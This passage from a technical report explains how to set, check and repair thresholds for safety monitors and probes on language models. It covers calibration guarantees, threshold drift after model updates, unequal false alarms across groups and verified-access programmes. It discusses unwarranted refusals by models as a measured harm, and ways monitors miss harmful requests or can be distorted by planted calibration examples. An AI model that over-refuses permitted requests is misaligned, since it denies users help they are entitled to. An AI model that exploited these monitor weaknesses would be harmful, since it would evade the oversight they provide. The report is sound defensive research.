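Tightening the limit from 1% to 0.1% makes sense only if a miss is at least 150,000 times as bad as an unwarranted refusal. Some people would accept that ratio for biological weapons, but few would for advice on shoplifting. A provider that sets a limit should publish the ratio it implies, so that others can argue about it.

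Hard limits also mean that a monitor just inside the limit passes while a nearly identical one just outside it fails. Kramár and colleagues tried a measure with strict cutoffs for false positives and found it too confusing for this reason. A limit on misses is even harder to apply, because the provider has to estimate the miss rate from a limited set of known attacks, and that estimate may not hold for new traffic.

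A cap on estimated risk can work better than a simple threshold when the system has more choices than answering or refusing. *Safety Game* (2025) selects among several candidate replies under such a cap, and reports a better trade-off than a simple threshold on the same Llama Guard scores. But the cap applies to the guard's estimates, so a harmful reply that the guard scores as safe barely counts toward it.

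A hard limit on misses works best at the first stage of a cascade, where a false positive leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In their cascade without probes, Cunningham and colleagues set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second classifier. They set the second classifier's threshold by its false-positive rate. Meeting the limit this way mostly takes extra computing time, but the limit does not cover harmful requests that the second classifier wrongly clears.

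## Whether a threshold keeps its promised error rate

To meet a target error rate, a developer sets the threshold at the score that achieves that rate on a sample of labelled requests. The error rate in later traffic can still miss the target, because the sample may be unrepresentative by chance, the traffic may differ from it, or an update to the model may change the activations that a probe reads.

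### How many examples a threshold needs

In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 examples that a classifier should pass. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of those examples. Only about half of the thresholds had a false-positive rate below 5% in the underlying population, because a threshold that only just meets its target in the sample leaves no margin for sampling error.

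To leave a margin, a developer can set the threshold just above the highest score in a sample of n benign requests. Let q be the score that exactly 1% of all benign requests exceed. The true false-positive rate is above 1% only if all n scores in the sample fall below q. Each score has a 99% chance of doing so, which makes the probability 0.99ⁿ if the requests are independent. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1%, the developer needs

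0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

which means 299 benign examples. A target of 0.1%, the one Cunningham and colleagues used, takes 2,995.

These are minimums, and a threshold above every benign score will miss many harmful requests. A larger sample allows a lower threshold with the same confidence. For a 1% target, the monitor can flag at most 4 of 1,000 benign examples (0.4%), but it can flag 83 of 10,000 (0.83%), which is much closer to the target.

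The examples have to be independent, so 299 messages from ten users are not enough. A limit on misses requires just as many harmful examples, which are much harder to collect.

### Conformal risk control

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, test two ways of choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee. One is conformal risk control. If the monitor flags k of n benign examples, the developer picks the most sensitive threshold for which

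(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the target rate. The added 1 treats the next benign request as if it were a false alarm.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this guarantee holds on average over both the new case and the calibration data, the examples used to set the threshold. If many developers each drew their own sample and set their own threshold, their true false-positive rates would average at most ε, but some would exceed ε.

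The other method keeps the true error rate within the target with high probability. It calculates an upper confidence bound on that rate at each threshold, then picks the most sensitive threshold whose bound is within the target. At 95% confidence, at most one developer in 20 would exceed the target. The table compares the methods for 1,000 benign examples and a 1% target. Its last row uses exact probabilities, and the bound that Schirmer and colleagues use is slightly more cautious.

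| Method | Benign examples it may flag | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Match the target in the sample | 10 | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 46% |
| 95% confidence | 4 | 3% |

Conformal risk control is therefore only slightly stricter than matching the target in the sample. For a 1% target, it needs at least 99 examples, compared with 299 for the stronger guarantee. It suits a provider that sets many thresholds and cares about its average error rate. A provider with a single threshold for a dangerous subject would want the stronger guarantee.

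In tests on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, both methods kept false alarms within their targets. Their detection rates depended on the score they used. A classifier trained to detect harm as a reply is generated caught nearly all harmful replies in one dataset, while Llama Guard's detection rate stayed below 80% in another. When Schirmer and colleagues scored Mistral-7B's mathematical solutions using the probabilities Mistral gave to its own words instead of a separate checking model, detection fell from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm rate of about 30%.

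Developers can use the same methods to limit misses instead, but the worse the score, the more false alarms they must then accept. The methods can't generally limit a weighted sum of the two errors, such as the one Kramár and colleagues minimise. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so the sum can rise or fall, and *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that the guarantee can fail badly when a loss can do both.

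### When traffic differs from the sample

Both guarantees assume that future requests resemble the calibration data. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Beyond AUROC* with four detectors that read a model's internal signals. They set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied them to benign prompts from real users in ToxicChat. The linear probe flagged 12.4% to 19.8% of these prompts, depending on the model. With 200 calibration prompts, chance could plausibly explain a rate of up to about 9%.

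A larger sample from Dolly would not have helped. One detector had a lower false-positive rate when the researchers set its threshold on an equally small sample from ToxicChat instead. Some of the probe's benign training examples also came from Dolly, which probably led it to score other Dolly prompts as unusually safe. Calibration prompts should therefore come from real traffic, not from the source of the training data.

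The linear probe's high detection rate had depended partly on excess false alarms. On Llama-3-8B, setting the threshold on ToxicChat lowered the probe's false-positive rate from 12.4% to 3.0%, but its average detection rate across twelve kinds of harmful prompt fell from 88% to 68%. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, no internal detector averaged more than 42% detection, although the best average AUROC was 0.96.

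Monitors that read text have the same problem. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes one that compares replies with known examples. For each of two models, its threshold flagged none of 192 legitimate calibration replies. If those replies had been independent and typical of later ones, the false alarm rate for each model would have been below about 1.6%, with 95% confidence. After the request templates and source formats changed, the monitor flagged 7.8% of one model's legitimate replies and 35.9% of the other's.

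### When the model changes

A probe's threshold can fail even if users send the same requests. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim kept linear probes and their thresholds fixed while replacing the underlying model. They tested 16 updates to public models with up to 9 billion parameters and repeated two of the updates on a second dataset, for 18 measurements in total. Each threshold had a target false-positive rate of 1% on the old model.

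The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 measurements and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The table shows six of the measurements.

| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base → instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
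| Llama-3-8B → Llama-3.1-8B, base models | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama-3-8B → Llama-3.1-8B, instruct models | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Phi-3-mini → Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| Qwen2-7B → Qwen2.5-7B, instruct models | 1.0 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 → v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The ratios are averages over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts, so the first is not exactly 15.12 divided by 1.01.

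Eight of the ten increases came from the study's first phase. Most of the updates in that phase replaced a base model, which has learned only to predict text, with a version trained to follow instructions. Few providers would make that change while a monitor was in use. The last four rows are closer to a routine upgrade. Two of those thresholds stayed near their targets, one roughly doubled its false alarms, and one detected half as much as before. The two phases also formatted prompts differently, so the kind of update may not explain why the first phase had more failures.

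The average false-positive rate can also hide a larger increase on the requests most at risk of unwarranted refusal. After the Phi update, the overall rate rose by only about 17%, but the probe flagged XSTest's safe prompts 2.2 times as often as before. After the first Mistral update, a probe at a middle layer flagged 48% of these prompts, up from 5%.

### Why AUROC stays the same

If an update adds 2 to every score, AUROC doesn't change because the requests stay in the same order, but many more requests score above a fixed threshold.

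Shire and Kim explain most of the changes with a model that uses just the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores. It converts each old score x to

x′ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the values after it. The share of converted scores at or above the old threshold is the model's estimate of the new false-positive rate.

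If benign scores follow a normal distribution and the update doesn't change their spread, the worst rise in the false-positive rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%, means that benign scores moved up by about 1.3 standard deviations. The threshold was 2.32 standard deviations above their mean before the update and 1.03 above it afterward. On the same assumptions, the rise in detection from 39.6% to 79.1% means that harmful scores moved up by about 1.1 of their own standard deviations. Both groups moved by similar amounts, which is why the ranking barely changed.

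A given shift multiplies the false-positive rate by more when the target is stricter. The same 1.3-standard-deviation shift would raise a 0.1% rate to about 3.6%, or 36 times the target. Even if the mean stayed the same, a 25% increase in the standard deviation would raise a 1.01% rate to about 3.2%.

Shire and Kim fixed their predictions about the model's accuracy before they had any scores from the second phase. In 90% of 63 measurements at several layers, the model's estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change. A version that allowed only a shift was that close in 73%. Among the 22 measurements where the rate had really moved, the full model was that close in 77%. The model uses scores from the updated system, so it can explain a change afterward but can't forecast it.

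### Checking and repairing a threshold

Earlier work used AUROC to judge whether a probe had gone stale. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop. Further training of the model caused large drops in 43% to 54% of measurements, depending on the training method, while storing the model's weights less precisely to save memory caused them in at most 3.3%. Duan's criteria help find probes that no longer rank requests well, but they classified none of Shire and Kim's 18 measurements as stale, including the one with a 15% false-positive rate.

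A better check needs no new labels. The developer keeps the benign prompts that set the threshold, runs them through the updated model and calculates the new mean and standard deviation of their scores. Assuming a normal distribution, the ratio of the new false-positive rate to the old one is roughly

G = Φ̄((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Φ̄((T − μ₀)/σ₀),

where T is the threshold and Φ̄(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution above z. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

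Across 156 measurements at different layers, this check flagged 92% of the cases where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 90% of the others. A rule based on AUROC flagged 2% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved. Counting how many stored prompts scored above the old threshold worked about as well as the formula, flagging 94% and clearing 89%.

To repair the threshold, the developer scores the same prompts on the updated model and sets a new threshold from those scores, without retraining the probe. In all nine first-phase measurements, this returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.98% and 1.02%, against a target of 1%. The new threshold doesn't restore detection. In the worst case, the repaired probe caught 62.6% of harmful prompts, compared with 71.3% before the update.

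Duan recommends mapping the new activations back towards the old ones instead, and found that this restored AUROC in all 111 cases that needed repair. Shire and Kim tried two versions of this method. One left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 every time, and the other did so in about half of the cases, so a developer who uses this method still has to check the threshold.

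A threshold set from current traffic instead of stored prompts can miss its target error rate, because the share of harmful requests in the traffic can change. In one test, Shire and Kim set the new threshold to flag the same share of unlabelled traffic as before. When harmful prompts rose from 1% of the traffic to 5%, the false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and the probe caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts. A developer who uses stored prompts has to protect them from tampering, since a few planted examples can distort the new threshold.

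### Good rankings, poor alarms

A monitor can keep its promised false-positive rate and still miss every harmful request. Suppose 6% of benign requests score higher than every harmful request, and the other 94% score lower than every harmful request. The AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that flags 5% of benign requests flags no harmful ones.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe that had to predict whether an AI agent built on Qwen2.5-7B was about to carry out a harmful action. Its AUROC was 0.92, yet at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent acted harmfully. Part of the gap arises because Gao calculated the AUROC over single attempts but counted alarms over cases of ten attempts each. One high score on a safe attempt made the whole case a false alarm, so the threshold had to be high enough to prevent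 most of these.

Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms flagged 18.7% to 20.0% of cases with safe attempts. Gao had set them with 95% confidence on 100 independent calibration cases, so a small sample doesn't explain the failure. If the test cases had resembled the calibration cases, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been less than 0.2%.

In another test, Gao had only 23 independent cases for calibration. Guaranteeing a false-positive rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence takes at least 29 cases, and a 5% limit takes at least 59. Gao therefore set no threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms. Reporting that as a false-positive rate of zero would have been misleading.

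Gao's results were better for a probe that predicts, before Llama-3.2-3B starts to reply, whether the model will refuse a request. On requests that weren't in the training data, the probe had an AUROC of 0.94. With a 5% target, it caught 71% of refusals and flagged 1.8% of the requests that the model answered. That might be good enough for the refusal score in a two-sided monitor, although it would leave 29% of refusals unexamined unless the system also checked finished replies.

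The probe with the highest AUROC may not be the best one at a given false-positive rate. In an exploratory test, Gao retrained the refusal probe to improve its ranking of requests only at low false-positive rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but with a 10% target the probe caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A version aimed at a 5% target caught only 57%, compared with 72% for the original. Developers should compare probes at the false-positive rate they intend to use.

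### Maintaining two thresholds

A two-sided monitor blocks answers to requests whose harm score is above one threshold, and flags refusals as suspect when the request's score is below another. A shift in the scores therefore pushes both thresholds towards the same kind of error. If an update raises all the scores, the system blocks more allowed requests and finds fewer of the model's wrongful refusals. If the scores fall, it misses more harmful requests and reverses more correct refusals. With normally distributed scores, a fall of 1.3 standard deviations would raise the share of correct refusals that it reverses from 5% to more than a third.

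The developer can check and repair the blocking threshold with stored benign prompts. The release threshold needs labelled warranted refusals instead, because its dangerous error is releasing one. The developer needs at least 59 of them to be 95% confident that the threshold releases at most 5% of warranted refusals. If 40% of the model's refusals are warranted, as in the earlier example, reviewers would have to label about 150 refusals to find 59.

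Automatic release needs far more evidence. If a bad answer is 1,000 times as harmful as an unwarranted refusal, the monitor must be about 670 times as likely to release an unwarranted refusal as a warranted one. A monitor that releases 80% of unwarranted refusals could then release only 0.12% of warranted ones. Showing that it meets this limit with 95% confidence takes about 2,500 warranted refusals, or more than 6,000 labelled refusals in total. Even with that much data, the threshold might have to be so low that the monitor releases far fewer than 80% of unwarranted refusals.

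Labelling errors can make this threshold too low or too high. If reviewers label some harmless requests as warranted refusals, those requests' low scores pull the threshold down and the monitor releases too few requests. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) describes a correction for this excess caution that still limits the error rate with high probability. It is more dangerous for reviewers to mistake innocent-looking harmful requests for harmless ones, because the sample of warranted refusals then lacks the low-scoring examples that should have kept the threshold down.

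Old labels also become less useful after the model is updated. A stored benign prompt remains benign whichever model processes it, but the new model may refuse different requests. If the update fixes the obvious mistakes, warranted refusals and hard cases will make up a larger share of the refusals that remain. The developer therefore needs a fresh sample of the new model's refusals, labelled under the current policy. Until reviewers have labelled enough of them, the safest course is to stop automatic releases and send suspected mistakes to a second check.

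## Setting thresholds for different groups of users

A threshold can meet its target false-positive rate across all users and still wrongly block some groups several times as often as others. Security professionals are one example, since their ordinary questions resemble requests for help with an attack. Some models also refuse a request more often when the user mentions their feelings. There could be similar gaps between users who differ in language, dialect, religion or race.

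### How one threshold treats two groups

Suppose a probe's scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution, and one group's harmless requests score half a standard deviation higher on average than everyone else's. The developer sets the threshold to flag 1% of other users' harmless requests, which puts it 2.33 standard deviations above their average score. That is 1.83 standard deviations above the group's average, so the probe flags 3.4% of the group's harmless requests.

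If the group sends a tenth of the harmless requests, the overall false-positive rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 3.4% ≈ 1.2%.

A developer who checks only the overall rate of flagged harmless requests sees that it is slightly above the 1% target. Raising the threshold until the overall rate is exactly 1% barely helps the group, whose rate is then 2.8%, against 0.8% for everyone else. Stricter targets widen the relative gap. A threshold that flags 0.1% of other users' harmless requests flags 0.48% of the group's, nearly five times the rate.

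If a group's harmless requests get higher harm scores than other users' do, a two-sided monitor wrongly blocks more of the group's answers and corrects fewer of its wrongful refusals. Suppose the monitor releases 80% of other users' wrongly refused requests because their harm scores are low enough. If the group's wrongly refused requests score half a standard deviation higher, the monitor releases only 63% of them.

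### Who is asking

A system can refuse a request because of who seems to be sending it or because of which group the request mentions. A student who isn't Jewish could be refused for the second reason when writing a school essay on Judaism. To measure the effect of the sender, researchers keep the request the same and change the clues about who is sending it.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, 2,219 sentence openings on gender, race, religion and politics from a dataset based on Wikipedia, and asked them to respond in one sentence. In some versions, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others, the user claimed no identity but wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English, Singapore English or standard American English.

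Prompts that stated a Black identity were refused more often, while prompts written in dialect were almost never refused. The sentence openings were mostly harmless, so most of the refusals were probably unwarranted. Replies to the dialect prompts were closer to the original Wikipedia text, but more negative about sensitive subjects, especially politics and religion.

Some of the drop could be due to the plea for help in both dialect instructions rather than the dialect itself, since the standard English version without a stated identity had no such plea. The researchers also wrote the dialect instructions with help from a language model, so real speakers might get different results.

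*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 personas in 16 open models. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, or how offensive it is, and any refusal counted as a false refusal. The personas appear to be roles for the model to adopt, since one kind of refusal listed is that the model cannot take on the persona. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about users.

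Averaged over models and tasks, the models refused 14.7% of the time with a Black persona, 12.3% with a white one and 4.2% with an able-bodied one. The choice of model and task mattered more than the choice of persona. On the offensiveness task, Llama-2-13B refused 87% of prompts with a persona and about 75% without one, Qwen2.5-32B refused none either way, and Qwen1.5-32B refused 17% with personas and none without. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas. The effect was much smaller in newer Llama and Qwen models, though Gemma's second generation refused more than its first.

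### Whom the request is about

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open models for both unwarranted refusals and harmful answers. On ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of benign prompts overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. In one case, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish. Refusals that depend on which group a prompt is about can therefore affect members of that group.

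Raw refusal rates by group can mislead if the prompts about one group are more often toxic. Suppose a model refuses 90% of toxic prompts and 5% of benign ones, whoever they mention. If 60% of the prompts about group A are toxic and 20% of those about group B, the model refuses 56% of the first set and 22% of the second, although it treats the groups identically. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by giving every group the same mix:

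adjusted rate = refusal rate on toxic prompts × overall toxic share + refusal rate on benign prompts × overall benign share.

With an overall toxic share of 40%, both groups in the example have an adjusted rate of 39%. In the audit, the correction changed refusal rates by up to 1.2 percentage points in Llama-3-8B and up to 2.2 in Teuken, a European model.

The audit also reports weaker protection for people with disabilities. Airavata-7B, an Indian model, gave harmful answers to 9% of toxic prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in any model. This part of the evidence is less solid, because Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers ranged only from 0.04% for prompts about Muslims to 0.20% for prompts about women, and the two AI judges disagreed much more about which answers were harmful than about which replies were refusals.

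Models also refuse harmful requests at different rates depending on which group the request targets. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, inserted 41 groups into 800 harmful requests and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3.1-70B. Across the models, refusals were most common when the target was Mexican, Jewish or transgender, and least common when the target was American, Canadian, French or Taoist. A lower refusal rate here means that a model more readily produces abuse about that group, so lowering every group's rate to match the lowest would lead to more abuse.

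### The same prompts in English and Swahili

Language is partly a fact about the user and partly a property of the text. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 4,900 unfinished sentences about social groups, such as one on what a given group is known for, both in English and machine-translated into Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts (3.4%) and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language. Of GPT-5.2's refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity, and it refused 17.8% of the English prompts about a Black person.

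Zhang and colleagues count all 169 as false refusals because the sentences are neutral. But according to their AI judge, about 43% of GPT-5.2's English completions and 45% of its Swahili ones contained a stereotype, so a provider that forbids stereotypes might consider some of the English refusals warranted. On that view, Swahili speakers got worse protection rather than the better service implied by the researchers' view. The translations also contained errors, including a wrong word for "Sikh", that may have changed how the model treated some prompts.

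### Whether probes have the same gaps

All of these results are based on what models wrote, not on probe scores. Zhang and colleagues examined the activations of Qwen-2.5-3B on 27 pairs of prompts, but they did so to trace how the two languages diverge inside the model, not to detect harm. Aziz and colleagues provide more relevant evidence, having found lower harm scores in languages with little training data. With a single threshold for all languages, speakers of those languages would see fewer false alarms, but more of their harmful requests would get through.

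A developer cannot infer how a probe treats different groups of users from how often the model refuses them, because the two can be biased in opposite directions. Haq and Saldías cite earlier studies in which automated detectors flagged harmless text in African American English disproportionately often, yet the models in their own test refused dialect prompts less often. A system that combined the two could therefore have a model that refuses dialect speakers less often and a detector that blocks them more often. Developers have to measure each stage separately, and then the whole system.

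### Why no threshold can be equal in every sense

A provider might want a monitor to have the same false-positive rate and the same miss rate for every group, and a given score to indicate the same probability that a request is harmful, whichever group it comes from. If harmful requests are more common in one group than in another, an imperfect monitor cannot meet all three conditions.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, a study of scores that predict reoffending, derives a version of this result for yes-or-no decisions. It follows from the definition of precision, the share of flags that are right:

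false-positive rate = π / (1 − π) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection rate,

where π is the group's base rate. Suppose 1% of one group's requests are harmful and 0.1% of another's. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 0.1% of harmless ones in both groups has a precision of about 90% in the first group and 47% in the second. To reach 90% in both while still catching 90% of harmful requests, it would have to flag only 0.01% of the second group's harmless requests. Harmless users in the first group would then be ten times as likely to face a wrongful block.

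Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for the scores themselves. Suppose the scores are calibrated in both groups, so that the average score in each group equals its base rate. Suppose also that harmful requests average x in both groups, and harmless ones average y. Then each group must satisfy

πx + (1 − π)y = π, or y = π(1 − x + y).

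The left side of the second equation is the same for both groups, but π differs, so 1 − x + y must be 0. That makes y = 0 and x = 1, so the only monitor that satisfies all the conditions is a perfect one, which gives every harmful request a score of 1 and every harmless request a score of 0.

Neither theorem justifies the gap in the two-group example. The probe scores one group's harmless requests too high, so it would flag that group more even if both groups had identical base rates. A better probe could remove that gap without making anything else worse.

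When groups differ in how often they make harmful requests, equal false-positive rates are a sensible default for refusals, since they give harmless users in every group the same protection from wrongful blocks. The share of flags that are correct will then differ between groups, but this is mostly a problem for the people who review flags. Thresholds chosen only to minimize the total harm from errors would be stricter for any group with a higher base rate, so its harmless members would be blocked more often because of what others do. This is hard to defend when the group is defined by religion or dialect, but stricter treatment of an account based on its own record of misuse is much easier to defend.

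### Ways to narrow the gap

A single threshold requires no information about users and is fine if measurements show that the gaps between groups are small. Otherwise, the developer could give the affected group its own threshold. Whether this reduces safety depends on how the monitor scores that group's harmful requests. The table continues the two-group example with a very good monitor, which scores other users' harmful requests four standard deviations above their harmless ones.

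| Threshold for the group | Harmless requests flagged | Misses, if the group's harmful requests also score higher | Misses, if they score the same as others' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for others | 3.4% | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| Half a standard deviation higher | 1.0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |

If one group's harmless requests score higher than other users', a developer can give that group a separate, higher threshold. If the group's way of writing raises all its scores equally, the separate threshold gives it the same error rates as everyone else, including a miss rate (the share of harmful requests not caught) of 4.7%. If only the harmless requests score higher, the separate threshold more than doubles the group's miss rate. The developer needs examples of harmful requests from the group to tell which is true.

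Group thresholds are also hard to apply in practice, because the system has to know who belongs to each group. Asking users for their race or religion, or guessing it from their writing, is intrusive, and anyone could get a looser threshold by claiming to belong to the group or imitating its writing style. Language is the best basis for a group threshold, since software can detect it without a profile of the user. But a dishonest user can switch to a language with a looser threshold, so each language's threshold needs its own check for harmful answers it fails to block.

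Retraining the probe on the group's benign requests addresses the cause and requires no group label when the probe is in use. The training data should also include harmful requests in the same style, since Karne's guard model learned to treat indirect wording as safe when most of its indirect examples were harmless. A provider can do this kind of retraining for a profession. Before retraining its biology classifier, Anthropic asked internal and external experts for feedback on the new rules, and it expected healthcare professionals to get more help with clinical tasks. But retraining cannot help when two people send the same words for different purposes. In that case, the provider needs information from outside the request.

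### Access for verified professionals

A verified role is one such piece of information. In 2025 Anthropic let some users bypass its output classifiers after staff checked whether their organisation was legitimate, complied with company policy and kept information secure. The company now runs formal programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's general models block most cyber work because the same skills help attackers and defenders, but that defenders need strong tools too. Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out three tiers.

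| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of work | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids | None |

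Applicants for the upper tiers must prove much more, such as an established security programme or testing accreditation. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government. It monitors members more closely, but the programme changes only the cyber safeguards, bans some activities in every tier, and warns members that they may still run into wrongful refusals and blocks. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) is therefore inaccurate in saying that members get models without their filters in return for the monitoring.

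The Life Sciences Verification Program offers Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with safeguards designed for professional research. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* similarly gives a less restricted service to selected institutions with service agreements. OpenAI considers their governance, biosafety and security controls when vetting them. The company concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

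Techtipsy's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) collects the main objections. Techtipsy, a product engineer, had asked Claude Code to look for security flaws in their own product. It found one that could be fixed in one line, but the safeguards stopped it before it made the change. The engineer objected to waiting several business days, having to provide identity documents, losing any exemption from data retention, and possibly being rejected anyway. They turned to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which confirmed the flaw and helped fix it. In this one case, a refused user moved to a model outside the provider's monitoring.

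Anthropic's two-day target for answering applications is reasonable for planned work but too slow to help a small company that is under attack. Applicants who qualify only for a lower tier than the one they requested get the lower tier while they wait, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic also says that nobody needs the programme to review code or patch known flaws. The engineer's experience suggests that it is hard to tell in practice which work needs the programme, although some of the work the post describes, such as testing whether a published exploit could affect a product, goes beyond patching.

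TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that other users also worry about identity checks, because their data could be stored and used for other purposes. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that the documents and selfies are held by Persona, an outside company whose contract lets it use them only for verification and for improving fraud prevention. Anthropic can view the records, for example to review an appeal, but does not copy the images. These limits address misuse by the two companies but can't rule out a leak.

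The objection about retention is partly wrong. Anthropic retains programme members' data to look for misuse, but an organisation that already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos keeps that exemption for internal work. Anthropic is also introducing a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Both arrangements are for organisations, so an independent researcher would generally have to accept retention.

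The most serious objection about fairness between groups is that some people are excluded. Individuals cannot apply for the two upper cyber tiers or, it seems, for OpenAI's programme. Free users of Claude cannot join the cyber programme. Anthropic's *Identity verification* rules out digital IDs, student cards and temporary paper documents, which could exclude a refugee with years of experience. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to expand access in the US and abroad. The cyber programme does let small testing firms without accreditation apply using certified staff and evidence of recent work instead.

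Verification can replace one gap between groups with another. People with a passport and an established employer may get fewer refusals than equally honest people without them. A provider could check for this by publishing approval rates and waiting times by country and size of organisation.

### One probe in two deployments

A verified role can justify a different threshold because it changes both the base rate of dangerous requests and the harm done by each kind of error. Suppose a company uses the same probe to detect dangerous questions about drugs and poisons in a public chatbot and in a hospital tool for verified clinicians. The numbers here are invented. An unwarranted refusal counts as one unit of harm on the public chatbot and five in the hospital, where it can delay care. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and clinicians' harmless questions score higher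 than the public's because they often concern overdoses.

| | Public chatbot | Hospital tool |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Cost of an unwarranted refusal | 1 | 5 |
| Cost of a miss | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average score of harmless requests | 0 | 1 |
| Average score of harmful requests | 4 | 4 |

Under the cost rule, the chatbot should refuse when the evidence favours harm by more than about 10 to 1, and the hospital tool when it does so by more than about 500 to 1. With normal scores of equal spread, the matching threshold is

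T = (m₀ + m₁)/2 + ln K / (m₁ − m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the average scores of harmless and harmful requests, and K is the required ratio. For the chatbot, T = 2 + 2.30/4 ≈ 2.58. For the hospital, T = 2.5 + 6.21/3 ≈ 4.57.

| Deployment and threshold | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests caught | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot at 2.58 | 0.50% | 92% | 12,700 |
| Chatbot at 4.57 | under 0.001% | 28% | 71,600 |
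| Hospital at 2.58 | 5.8% | 92% | 289,000 |
| Hospital at 4.57 | 0.018% | 28% | 8,000 |

Using the public threshold in the hospital would block about one in 17 clinical questions. Using the hospital threshold for the public would let through nearly three-quarters of harmful requests. About a third of the difference between the two thresholds comes from clinicians' higher scores, and the rest comes from the base rate of harmful requests and how serious each kind of error is.

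Even at its best threshold, the probe does little for the hospital. With no monitor, the ten harmful requests in a million would cause a loss of 10,000 units, and blocking at 4.57 reduces that loss by only a fifth. The hospital would do better to lower the threshold and send flagged requests to a cheap second check, or log them for later review, than to refuse them immediately.

The hospital threshold also depends on verification working. If stolen accounts raised the share of harmful requests to 1 in 10,000, the best threshold would fall to about 3.8, where the probe catches 58% of harmful requests and flags 0.25% of harmless ones. This risk is a good reason for login security requirements like Anthropic's. A separate deployment also doesn't help nurses whose clinics don't have it. They still have to use the public chatbot, which flags 5.8% of clinical questions, so the public probe still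 needs retraining on harmless medical questions.

### Steps for a deployer

1. Choose the groups to check before looking at results. Include languages, dialects and professions whose harmless requests are likely to resemble harmful ones, and list separately the groups that requests may mention.

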